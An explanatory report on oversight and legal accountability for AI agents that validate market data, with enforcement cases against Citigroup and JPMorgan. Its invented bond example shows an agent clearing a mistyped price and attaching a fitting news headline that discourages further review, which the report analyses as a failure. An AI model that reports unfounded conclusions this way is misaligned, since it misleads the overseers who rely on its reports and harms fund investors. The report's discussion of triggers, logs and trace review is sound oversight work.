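# Human oversight and accountability when AI agents validate financial market data

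## What market data validation is and what an AI agent does in it

Market data validation means checking prices, trade records and regulatory reports before anyone relies on them. Banks, fund managers, exchanges, data vendors and regulators all do it, mostly with software that tests each record against simple conditions and marks those that look wrong as alerts. Until recently, a person then checked another source, perhaps called a dealer, and decided whether the data were right.

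AI agents can now do much of that second job. A validation agent is an AI system that investigates a suspect record in several steps, using tools such as a price database or a news search. It then clears the alert (accepts the record), corrects the record, or escalates the matter (passes it to a person). Researchers have published a multi-agent design for checking market data anomalies, and the UK regulator has its own agent. When an agent clears a wrong price, someone must still be accountable for the error, and the firm needs to decide in advance which conclusions a person should see before they take effect.

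Banks also use the word "validation" for model validation, the separate job of testing whether a model works as intended. When a bank uses an agent to check prices, its staff also have to test whether the agent works as intended.

### The data, and who checks them

The most familiar market data are the prices of securities and the quotes at which dealers offer to buy or sell them. Many bonds go days without a trade, so their daily price is often a vendor's estimate, built from quotes and from trades in similar bonds. A trade record gives the price, quantity, time and venue of a deal. Instrument details, or reference data, describe the security, such as its identifying code, currency and maturity date.

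The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, uses reference data to determine which trades firms must report. Under new guidance in the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), a firm that trades a derivative outside a trading venue compares the contract's classification and terms with the instrument details the FCA publishes. If they match, the firm should treat the contract as reportable. An error in a single field, in either the firm's data or the FCA's, can lead the firm to the wrong conclusion about whether to report.

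The firm then sends a transaction report, an account of the trade that the regulator uses to look for market abuse. In the UK it has 65 fields, which the FCA will cut to 52 in April 2028. It is easy to confuse with a trade report, which is published so that other traders can see prices and volumes. The UK government's *Data Reporting Services Regulations 2023 Draft SI* (2023) lists three separate services: publishing trade reports, sending transaction details to the FCA, and merging trade reports from many venues into one live feed.

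Several teams in a firm may use the same closing price. The valuation team uses it to value a fund or trading book, and the risk team adds it to a price history from which it estimates possible losses. Trade surveillance, which monitors orders and trades for signs of market abuse, also needs it, because a large order looks more suspicious just before a sharp price move than on a quiet day. An error in the price when it enters the firm therefore affects several teams. A-Team Insight's *Agentic AI's Data Quality Imperative* reports that speakers at a London conference described a domino effect in which old data do more damage the further they travel. The head of a database company, who has a commercial interest in the subject, opened the discussion, but the mechanism is clear.

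Trading venues, benchmark administrators (who calculate indices and reference rates) and data vendors are upstream suppliers, so their mistakes reach every customer. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* report for wholesale markets covers venues and benchmark administrators together with the companies that handle firms' reports. Clearing houses, settlement systems and similar infrastructures are exploring the use of AI to detect odd transactions and inconsistent data, according to the June 2026 consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its draft uses the word "exploring", which does not establish how many of these AI systems are live.

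The regulator is at the end of the chain. According to the FCA speech *Composing the future*, the FCA receives over 8 billion transaction reports a year under the main UK regime, plus 400 million order book messages and 53 million derivative reports every day. Its Market Data Processor, the system that takes in transaction reports, applies validation rules on arrival. Firms and venues that submit directly may run their own extra tests first, according to the FCA's *Transaction reporting resources* page.

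A report that passes those rules can still be wrong. The FCA is dropping foreign exchange derivatives from the regime partly because reports on them had persistent quality problems, and partly because it gets more reliable data on the same trades elsewhere. Firms can ask the FCA for samples of the data it holds and reconcile them with their own records. More firms do this each year, though fewer than the FCA expects, according to ACA's consultancy summary, *FCA Market Watch 70*. In ACA's own analysis, 97 per cent of firms had data quality issues. A figure that high, from a company that advises on reporting, probably includes many small errors as well as serious ones.

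### The standard checks

The most basic check is for completeness, for example whether every bond in the portfolio has a price, or whether the order feed delivered as many messages as the venue sent. A timeliness check tests whether the record arrived before the cut-off and has today's date. A range check compares a value with limits, which may be absolute (a traded quantity cannot be negative) or relative to the last accepted value (for instance, a daily move of no more than 5 per cent).

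A stale-price check flags a value that has not moved for several days. It catches errors that a timeliness check misses, because a vendor may send the same number every evening with a new date. A cross-source check compares one vendor's price with another's, or a transaction report with the firm's own trade record. This is usually the most informative check, but it depends on the sources being independent. If two vendors take their quote from the same dealer, their prices will match even when the dealer's quote is wrong.

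Most of these checks need a tolerance, and tightening it reduces misses (bad records accepted as good) but increases false alarms (good records marked as suspect). For example, if a firm lowers its limit on daily price moves from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the check will catch more bad prices but also flag many correct ones on a volatile day.

False alarms take up limited staff time. The FCA's *Market Watch 82*, a newsletter on reporting, describes a firm that moved people from daily work to a large exercise to resubmit old reports. Handling alerts became a lower priority, and the accuracy of the firm's daily reporting fell. The firm restored its priorities by assigning separate staff to the resubmission. Other firms had reporting problems too, and the FCA received 241 notifications of reporting breaches in the first quarter of 2025. Handling alerts is an obvious candidate for an agent because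 the work is repetitive and always short of staff.

### One alert, handled by a rule, a model and an agent

In this invented example, a corporate bond closed today at 98.40, which means 98.40 for every 100 of nominal amount. Vendor A sent 89.40 because someone swapped the first two digits. Vendor B sent 98.35, which is yesterday's price with yesterday's date. A fund that holds 10 million nominal of the bond has yesterday's 98.35 on file, and nobody there has seen today's price of 98.40.

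A fixed rule with a 5 per cent limit raises an alert, since 89.40 is 9.1 per cent below the price on file. A 10 per cent limit would have let the bad price through. Depending on how the firm has written the rule, the system may then hold the price until a person reviews it, or carry yesterday's price forward. Here, using yesterday's 98.35 instead of the correct 98.40 would have caused an error of only 5,000 on the position. But if the bond had really fallen to 89.40, carrying the old price forward would have overvalued the holding by 895,000.

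A statistical model replaces the fixed limit with an estimate from past data. Suppose the bond's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A fall of 8.95 points is then more than 22 standard deviations, and the model gives the record a very high anomaly score. A model can also suggest a price. The FSB's draft describes one that groups a hard-to-price security with similar securities and uses their prices as a guide. If comparable bonds barely moved today, the estimate would be near 98, and an analyst could compare it with 89.40.

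A real collapse in the bond's price and a typing error both break the limit and score as extreme, so a person has to find out which one caused the fall.

The FSB defines agentic AI as systems that carry out complex, extended tasks autonomously, often making decisions and acting with limited human oversight. In practice, a validation agent picks which tool to call, what to search for and when to stop looking. A rule behaves the same way until somebody edits it, but an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains a new tool or receives a new prompt. The FSB makes this point about agents in its final text of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

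Here is what the agent does with the bond.

| Step | Evidence the agent had | What the agent did | Where a person could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the alert | Vendor A: 89.40, dated today. Price on file: 98.35 | Confirmed a fall of 9.1 per cent and began to investigate | An analyst could take over every alert on a move this large |
| Compare sources | Vendor B: 98.35, dated yesterday | Set vendor B aside as out of date | With no second price dated today, an analyst could ask a dealer for a quote |
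| Search the news | A headline: a rating agency has cut the issuer by one notch | Took the downgrade as the cause of the fall | An analyst reading the search terms would see that the agent looked only for reasons for a fall |
| Conclude | Nothing new | Cleared 89.40 as genuine | A reviewer could refuse approval, given the effect on the fund |
| Release the price | No further check | Passed 89.40 to the fund's valuation | A monitor could pull the price before the fund publishes its value |

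Most of these steps are defensible individually. Vendor B's price was old, and the downgrade did happen. But the agent's inference was faulty, because although a downgrade could explain a fall in the price, the only evidence of a fall was the disputed price itself. The agent also didn't consider that the first two digits of 89.40 might have been swapped, even though swapping them gives 98.40, which is suspiciously close to yesterday's price (within 0.05). It could also have checked the issuer's other bonds, since a shock big enough to take nine points off one of them should have hit the rest.

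The fund therefore carries the holding at 8.94 million when it is worth 9.84 million, an undervaluation of 900,000. In a fund of 100 million, this lowers the unit price by 0.9 per cent. Investors who sell their units that day receive too little, and those who buy underpay at the expense of everyone who stays.

The rule raised a correct alert, and the agent turned it into a miss. In some ways this is worse than an alert nobody has looked at, because the agent also attached a news story that gives the next person to open the record a reason to leave it alone.

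This is why an agent's final answer alone is poor evidence of how well it works. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that in finance, choosing the wrong tool, giving a tool the wrong input or failing to escalate can matter more than how fluent the answer is, and that an answer that looks correct can hide a faulty step. It recommends that validators examine the trace, which is the full sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. It is a position paper from a company that validates such systems for financial institutions, and it relies more on experience than on measurement, but the bond example supports its argument. If the issuer's bond had really dropped to 89.40 that day, the same agent with the same headline would have been right by luck, and a test that scored only its conclusions would have counted a success.

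### Points at which a person can step in

With a human in the loop, a person must approve a conclusion before it takes effect. The FSB's draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed. The bond's price of 89.40 would have waited in a queue until an analyst accepted or rejected it. The analyst might still have accepted it, because the agent's note offers a plausible explanation and the queue may be long. People tend to accept automated conclusions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

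With a human on the loop, the agent's conclusions take effect at once, while a person monitors them and can intervene. The draft gives a low confidence score as one occasion to intervene. That might not have helped here, because an agent that has found a news story to fit the price may well report high confidence. The person also needs time to act before a conclusion is used. At a fund that calculates its value once a day, that is perhaps a few hours. The panel covered by A-Team Insight warned that when agents feed one another, errors can repeat so fast that intervention becomes very difficult.

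Firms can also mix the two with an approval trigger, a condition set in advance that requires the agent to stop and ask a person. In its final text, the FSB calls on firms to set clear triggers based on risk, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Several plausible triggers would have stopped the bond price: a move of more than 5 per cent, no second source dated today, or an effect on the fund above 100,000. The missing second source is probably the best trigger, because it bears on whether the agent has any evidence at all. A trigger based on size alone would send hundreds of genuine moves to the same few analysts on a day when the whole market falls.

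The conference panel described a looser version of the idea, an "autonomy slider" that gives agents more freedom with simple trades and less with complex ones negotiated off-exchange. That may suit trade booking, which was the panel's example, but it would be a weak guide for price checks because simple instruments can have errors too. The two swapped digits were in the price of a plain corporate bond, which is about as simple as an instrument gets.

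Whichever arrangement a firm picks, it needs an audit log, which records what the agent saw and did so that someone else can examine it later. The panel compared this to a flight recorder. The FSB's draft more specifically lists the reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools the agent used, and the outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. It presents this record as a way to help people understand the system, but not as a full explanation of how it works. For the bond, an entry that reads "cleared, consistent with downgrade" would be nearly useless. The log should include the search terms, the headline and its time, and both vendors' prices with their dates, and should note that no other current price was available.

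Three groups within a firm usually share responsibility for this work. The business, here the valuation team, owns the data and runs the daily checks, so it is also responsible for the agent's conclusions. Control functions such as risk and compliance set the standards and challenge the results. Internal audit tests whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board. In transaction reporting, the FCA looks for separated duties and written ownership of reporting logic and controls, according to the summary of its guidance in Grant Thornton's *FCA consults on UK transaction reporting reforms*. The FSB's draft similarly assigns staff who did not design or build an AI system to monitor it.

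For the bond, that would mean a control team getting its own quote from a dealer some days later, finding a price between 98 and 99, and asking the valuation team why its books had 89.40. The check is useful because the dealer's quote is independent of the agent's sources. If the team instead reran the same agent on the same vendor feed and headline, it would most likely clear 89.40 again. Internal audit might also read the logs for a sample of cleared alerts.

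## Enforcement cases and failures in market data checks

Regulators usually publish the facts when they penalise a firm, and some notices are detailed enough to follow a failed check minute by minute. The most useful recent ones concern Citigroup's London broker-dealer and JPMorgan. The systems that failed were ordinary software (limits, filters and data feeds), not AI agents. But the work around them, such as reading warnings and deciding which ones matter, is work a validation agent would take on.

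### Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket (a set of shares traded together) and another for the number of index units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was worth roughly $444 billion across 349 stocks.

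The trader checked the size but looked at only one field, which multiplies the number of units by the index price. The external price feed was down that morning, so the software used minus 1 as the price. The field showed minus 58,000,000, as it would for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

This was a failure of data validation as well as a typing error. A completeness check would have found that the index had no price, and the simplest range check would have rejected a price of minus 1. Even a blank field would have been safer, because it would have given the trader a reason to look at the other totals.

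Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks. The software did not require the trader to scroll through the list, and the trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click.

One of the soft warnings concerned the basket's total value, which was wrong. But the calculation depended on the same missing price, so instead of a figure the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (wave notional is the bank's term for that total). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also investigated. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message.

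Both regulators rightly criticised the design of the pop-up, but the long list does not fully explain what went wrong.

A second box then appeared for final confirmation, showing the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK on that too. A clearer warning would probably have helped, but the box showed the total correctly, and the trader approved it even though it was more than 3,000 times the intended value.

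The FCA put most weight on a missing hard block. London had no limit on the total value of a basket that a trader could not override, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013. In 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the whole London order. The controls that London did have stopped a good deal of it:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
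| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on the order screen stopped some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused others on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended others during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which also limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of continental European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, but the FCA states only that this fall coincided with Citigroup's sales.

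A control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage might have reduced the sales further. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems, and the change may have been sensible at the time. But nobody reviewed the new level for more than two years, long after the reason for it had passed.

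### Why the monitoring teams missed it

The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order, it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, each for an order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. When clients asked why the market was falling, the desk called other trading desks and searched the newswires, while the alerts about its own firm's orders were in its monitoring system. The agent in the bond example also searched the news to explain a fall that a mistyped number had caused.

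Staffing was part of the problem. The FCA found that a post on the absent team had been vacant for a year, despite the firm's efforts to fill it. Cover from another desk is a weak substitute if the people providing it don't normally handle those alerts and have their own work to do.

A second team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. The remaining eight presumably looked like a minor problem. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

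A validation agent that clears alerts has the same effect as this filter on the people who receive the remaining alerts. Besides seeing the few alerts the agent passed on, they need to know how many it cleared and what those had in common. A reviewer who sees eight escalations should also be able to see that the agent cleared 226 other alerts from the same trader within minutes.

The trader eventually found the error after opening a separate risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected a long position (a net holding) of about $1.1 billion, but the system showed a short position of $800 million and growing, meaning that the desk had sold more than it held. The trader returned to the order screen and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30. The risk system was useful because it measured what the desk had actually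 sold, regardless of what the trader had meant to enter.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000 for failures of care and risk control and breaches of the rules on algorithmic trading. Neither fine was imposed on a named manager. Citigroup had already fixed the main gap by adding a $4 billion basket limit in London 11 days after the incident, which suggests that the nine-year delay had little to do with technical difficulty.

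### Earlier failures at Citigroup

The mistaken order was live for 14 minutes, but the PRA's case covers April 2018 to May 2022. It includes several smaller incidents, some of which are closer to everyday data checking than the mistaken order was.

In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which had to place matching buy and sell orders at the closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's size limit, so the exchange rejected them. The desk that handled rejections saw the rejected buy order, split it into smaller pieces and got 2 million shares into the closing auction. It did not see the rejected sell order until after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

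The monitoring system did not link related orders or rank alerts by size, so the desk worked through the alerts one by one. The desk's repair of the buy order was reasonable in isolation, but the loss came from repairing only one order of a pair. An agent that receives alerts one at a time could make the same mistake with trade records, for example by correcting the quantity on a purchase but not on the matching sale.

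In November 2020 a trader dismissed the same kind of pop-up that failed in 2022. It correctly warned that price limits would apply to the orders. A software update had mistakenly applied a rule for clients' orders to the bank's own trades, and nobody had told the trading desk. The loss was minor, but the trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm therefore had evidence, eighteen months before the $444 billion order, that poor data were producing so many warnings that traders dismissed correct ones.

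In August 2020 its internal auditors also reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and they rated only 66 per cent of the controls they tested as effective. Compliance staff made a similar point about overrides in October. A record of how often and how quickly traders overrode warnings would have given managers a fair idea of whether anyone was reading them. A firm could keep the same record for analysts who approve an agent's conclusions. If they approve nearly everything within a few seconds, the approval step is probably catching few errors, whether because of haste or automation bias.

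The PRA describes another weakness in a system that sent price quotes to clients. Traders changed its maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. Only 31 of these changes were increases, and the traders did not know that they needed approval. An approval trigger for an agent could similarly offer little protection if the team that runs the agent can raise the threshold whenever the approval queue gets long.

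The May 2021 incident is perhaps the most relevant to agents. Citigroup's systems began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. The exchange noticed, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders 18 minutes later, after 1,066,493 had been sent. The problem began with a request in January to switch off some checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the control against duplicate orders, as well as checks on volume and price. The people monitoring the algorithm received no alert because the control that would have raised it was off.

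An absence of alerts can mean either that the data are clean or that the check has stopped working. A firm can tell which by regularly feeding in a record it knows is wrong and seeing whether an alert appears. When an AI agent validates the data, the test should cover the whole chain, from the rule that raises the alert to the price the valuation team receives. After the 2022 incident, the PRA required Citigroup to hire an outside expert, who found that the bank had tested its algorithms one system at a time and never tested how an order moved across systems.

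The PRA acknowledges that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had raised during the period. The basket limit shows that a serious gap can remain despite a large repair programme.

### JPMorgan's missing surveillance data

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) imposed a £12,553,800 penalty on the same Citigroup firm in London for failing to fully implement new market abuse surveillance requirements between November 2015 and January 2018. As a result, the firm could not effectively monitor some of its trading. The longest and largest gap in these cases was at JPMorgan.

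Banks have to watch for spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. These orders often never become trades, so a surveillance system needs the order messages (instructions to place, change or cancel an order) as well as the completed trades. In about 2014, JPMorgan began using an outside company's system to monitor futures trading. The bank did not configure some of the data feeds properly, and the system never received complete data from several exchanges.

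JPMorgan failed to monitor billions of order messages, more than 99 per cent of them, on one US futures exchange from 2014 through 2021, according to the *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. JPMorgan said most of the unmonitored messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that reached the exchange through the bank.

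Every quarter, JPMorgan reconciled some of the data in its surveillance systems to make sure that the data were complete. But it left out the feeds directly from exchanges, because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data did not need testing.

The assumption was flawed because accurate data can still be incomplete. An exchange's record of its own orders is probably as accurate as any, but the bank still needed to check that all of it had arrived. This requires little more than comparing the number of messages the exchange sent with the number the bank received, and almost any tolerance for a mismatch would have caught a 99 per cent shortfall.

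Surveillance staff cannot review an alert about an order that the system never received. Human review usually begins with an alert or a conclusion, so it cannot catch missing records. Better analysts would not have helped, nor would an AI agent that investigated every alert perfectly or a rule requiring a person to approve each of its conclusions. Firms need a separate completeness check, and someone other than the agent's operators should probably be responsible for it.

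The bank discovered the gap itself in June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange. It then reviewed its surveillance worldwide, found gaps of varying size on at least 30 venues, and told the CFTC. The bank said it had closed them all by 2023.

In September 2020, JPMorgan settled earlier spoofing charges with the CFTC. As part of that settlement, it described improvements to its surveillance, including coverage of more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The CFTC accepted the settlement with these assurances while much of the surveillance data was missing, though the bank has told the CFTC that it did not know of the gaps at the time. The number of exchanges a system covers is a poor measure of its coverage unless someone also counts the messages from each one.

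### Penalties and repairs at JPMorgan

Three US regulators penalised JPMorgan companies in 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $250 million penalty in its *Consent Order*. The Federal Reserve (2024) added about $98.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) imposed $200 million but counted $100 million of the payments to the other two regulators towards this, so the total was about $448 million.

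The Federal Reserve and the CFTC date the failure from 2014 to 2023, while the OCC found deficiencies "since at least 2019". These dates are compatible because "at least" means the deficiencies could have begun earlier.

These orders penalised no individuals, although the OCC kept the right to act against people connected with the bank. A separate OCC *Consent Order* set out the corrective work and required the bank's plan to identify who was responsible for completing it. The CFTC required the chief compliance officer and another senior executive to sign a statement once the work was finished. Making a named person responsible for each data feed in 2014 would have been more useful.

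The required repairs are also a reasonable checklist for a firm that plans to use an agent to check its data feeds. The OCC told the bank to keep a complete inventory of trading venues, to automate the reconciliation of order and trade data where it could, and to assess how a change in one system would affect the systems before and after it. The bank also had to search the missed data for misconduct, and it could not add a trading venue until the OCC confirmed that it did not object. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reported that the OCC ended this order on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason.

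CFTC Commissioner Johnson (2024) connected the case with AI in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*. She wrote that reliance on an outside provider is no defence to a breach, and that even compliance programmes that use AI may fail. This is one commissioner's view, and the order itself does not mention AI. But the outcome fits her first point, since JPMorgan paid even though the surveillance system it used was another company's. A firm that buys a validation agent from a vendor should expect the same treatment.

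### Limits of the case record

These cases came to light partly by luck. A trader opened a risk system for another reason, an exchange complained about a flood of orders, and a bank was connecting to a new venue. In each case, the control that should have caught the problem had missed it, was switched off or did not cover the data. There are probably similar gaps that nobody has found, but their number can't be estimated from the notices. The notices also don't record how often a pop-up made a trader stop and correct an order, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for such warnings.

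Another limitation is that Citigroup settled, which cut both of its 2024 fines by 30 per cent and saved it about £26 million. A firm with that much at stake may accept findings it could have disputed. Some would be hard to dispute, since a $4 billion limit would have stopped a $444 billion basket. Others are less certain. For example, no court or tribunal tested how much a better pop-up would have helped a trader who also accepted the final confirmation.

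JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings, but it admitted the CFTC's account of how large the gaps were and what caused them. The "golden source" explanation is therefore better supported than most findings in a settlement. Johnson argued for admissions, saying they promote accountability and may deter others. They also make a case more useful to firms that want to learn from it.

A lack of published penalties would be weak evidence that AI agents check market data well, because penalties can come years after a failure. Citigroup's fines took two years, even though its order disrupted trading publicly. JPMorgan's gap opened in 2014, and the penalties came ten years later. On those timetables, an agent that began approving bad records in 2025 might not lead to a public enforcement order until 2027 or 2035.

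An enforcement case involving an AI agent might be hard to recognise, because regulators charge firms with breaching a duty, whatever technology they used. The CFTC charged JPMorgan with a failure to supervise, and the FCA's charges against Citigroup included a lack of skill, care and diligence. A firm whose agent had cleared thousands of wrong prices could face the same charges, and the regulator might mention the agent only in the detailed facts.

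## Who answers in law for a validation agent's conclusion

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on market data before AI agents existed. The rules place duties on firms and on certain people in them, and those duties are the same whether an analyst, a spreadsheet or an agent does the work. An AI system cannot take over a duty because it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review requested by the FCA's board, cites the Law Commission of England and Wales on this point. The review covers retail finance, but its remarks on accountability are also relevant to market data.

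If an agent's mistake breaks a rule, a firm or a person has to answer for it. But that firm or person may not be the one who could have prevented the mistake, and the company that supplied the wrong data may never pay for it.

### Duties on firms

A firm's position depends partly on whether the rule requires a correct result or only a reasonable system for getting one.

Article 26 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), an EU law that the UK copied into its own law when it left the EU, requires an investment firm to report "complete and accurate details" of its trades by the end of the next working day. If a validation agent changes a correct price to a wrong one and the firm reports the wrong price, the firm has broken the rule, however carefully it tested the agent. The regulator might choose not to penalise a handful of such errors.

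A partial exception applies when a firm reports through a trading venue or an approved reporting mechanism (ARM), a company licensed to submit reports for others. The firm is not responsible for failures "attributable to the ARM or trading venue", but it must still take reasonable steps to verify the reports. So the ARM answers for the error if its agent alters a correct quantity, unless the firm's own agent had already altered it, in which case the firm does. A software company that merely sells the firm an agent is not an ARM, so the exception doesn't cover its mistakes.

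Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, requires a brokerage to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. One wrong clearance would not normally breach the rule, but a brokerage that let an agent clear thousands of alerts without checking any of them would have a much weaker defence. The rule mostly concerns the supervision of people, and an agent is not one of a brokerage's "associated persons". The rule probably still covers the agent's work, because the staff who use the agent are associated persons and the brokerage also needs written procedures for each type of business it does. Final responsibility for supervision "shall rest with the member", meaning the brokerage.

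Rule 2a-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to US investment funds when a security has no reliable quoted price from an active market, as with most corporate bonds. The fund must then determine a fair value in good faith. Its board may assign this job to the investment adviser but must continue to oversee the work. The board cannot assign the job to a pricing vendor, let alone an AI system.

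The adviser must test its valuation methods and monitor each pricing service. Its duties include "initiating price challenges as appropriate", which means telling a vendor that a price looks wrong and asking for the evidence behind it. When the agent in the bond example cleared 89.40, it in effect decided not to challenge vendor A. Under Rule 2a-5, that decision belongs to the adviser. The rule also requires the adviser to list the job titles of those responsible for fair values and keep their work reasonably separate from portfolio management.

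The EU's rules on detecting market abuse are unusual because they explicitly require human work. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957, trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades must ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" when they look for suspicious orders and transactions. The regulation does not define "appropriate". It probably does not require a person to examine every alert, since it expects software to do much of the screening. But a firm whose agent closed every surveillance alert without a person reading any of them would struggle to show that it had complied.

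Firms must also keep their analysis of possible abuse for five years, including their reasons for reporting or not reporting a case. An agent's note on a cleared alert could therefore become part of a legal record. A firm may buy data analysis and alerts from another company, but it remains fully responsible and needs enough in-house expertise to judge the service's quality. These duties apply to trade surveillance, so they would not cover a bond price that a fund used only for valuation.

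If the wrong price had gone into a bond index, the EU Benchmarks Regulation might apply. It requires an index administrator to have a "permanent and effective oversight function" for all aspects of providing the benchmark. Where outside firms contribute data, this function also monitors how the administrator challenges and validates their contributions. This would include monitoring any agent that does the validating. Since January 2026 the regulation has applied mainly to critical and significant benchmarks, so many smaller bond indices are probably outside it.

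### The UK senior managers regime

In the UK, regulators can also act against the individual in charge. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA has to prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent or stop the breach. Lawyers call this the duty of responsibility. In 2013 Parliament passed a tougher version for banks that would have required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but it repealed that requirement before it took effect.

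A firm can therefore be liable even when none of its managers is. If an agent puts a wrong price into a transaction report, the firm has broken Article 26, but the manager in charge may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask.

The FCA's conduct rules are a separate ground for action. They require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is under effective control and that any delegation is to "an appropriate person" whom the manager then oversees. An agent is not a person, so on a natural reading the delegate would be the head of valuation who runs it, and a manager cannot satisfy the delegation rule by pointing to the agent.

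The FCA and the PRA have decided against creating a separate senior manager role for AI, and it isn't obvious which existing senior manager should answer for a validation agent's conclusion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, attention will usually fall on the chief operations function, which normally looks after technology, and on the chief risk function. But it thinks other managers are unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to those two. For a wrong bond price, the executive responsible for valuation would be an obvious candidate, even if another manager bought the software.

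The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an AI tool that handles customers' cases. The tool tested well, and the manager who approved it knew it might fail unpredictably and put imperfect safeguards in place. In 95 per cent of cases, customers get the same outcome as before in two days instead of a month, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current regime.

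The example is sympathetic, and the answer could change if the failures followed a pattern. Suppose a validation agent handles 2,000 price alerts a month and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If most of those 100 errors involved bonds with only one current price, a manager who knew only the average error rate would have missed a pattern they could have found with a simple breakdown. A reasonable manager would probably ask which alerts the agent gets wrong, as well as how many.

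### Why the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", who should be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act also requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would suit validation agents well, but such agents are not obviously high-risk under the Act.

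Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The entries closest to finance cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, not checking the price of a corporate bond. The entry on critical infrastructure does not appear to cover exchanges either. It is limited to safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities, and the Act's recitals take their definition of critical digital infrastructure from another EU law, which lists financial market infrastructure separately.

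Some validation agents are borderline cases. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an agent that also scored analysts on their mistakes could count as high-risk. An agent that checks the data behind consumer credit scores could also count as high-risk if a court treated that check as part of the credit assessment.

Even then, the duty does not yet apply. Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI systems in regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

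### Who answers for the misvalued bond

Suppose the fund in the bond example is a UK authorised fund, and this time an analyst approved the agent's conclusion before the price of 89.40 went into the valuation.

| Who | Regulatory liability | Liability to investors | Contractual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (the analyst) | Possible, if the approval was careless in the circumstances | Normally none | None |
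| Data owner (the head of valuation) | Possible, especially for poor approval triggers or too few staff | Normally none | None |
| Control function | Its staff answer for their own failures, such as never sampling cleared alerts | Normally none | None |
| Senior manager | Yes, if the firm broke a rule and the manager did not take reasonable steps | Normally none | None |
| Firm (the fund manager) | Yes | Yes | Can claim against its suppliers |
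| Data vendor | Usually none for an ordinary price feed | Unlikely | The firm can claim, subject to exclusions and caps |
| AI developer | Usually none | Unlikely | The firm can claim only if it has a contract with the developer |

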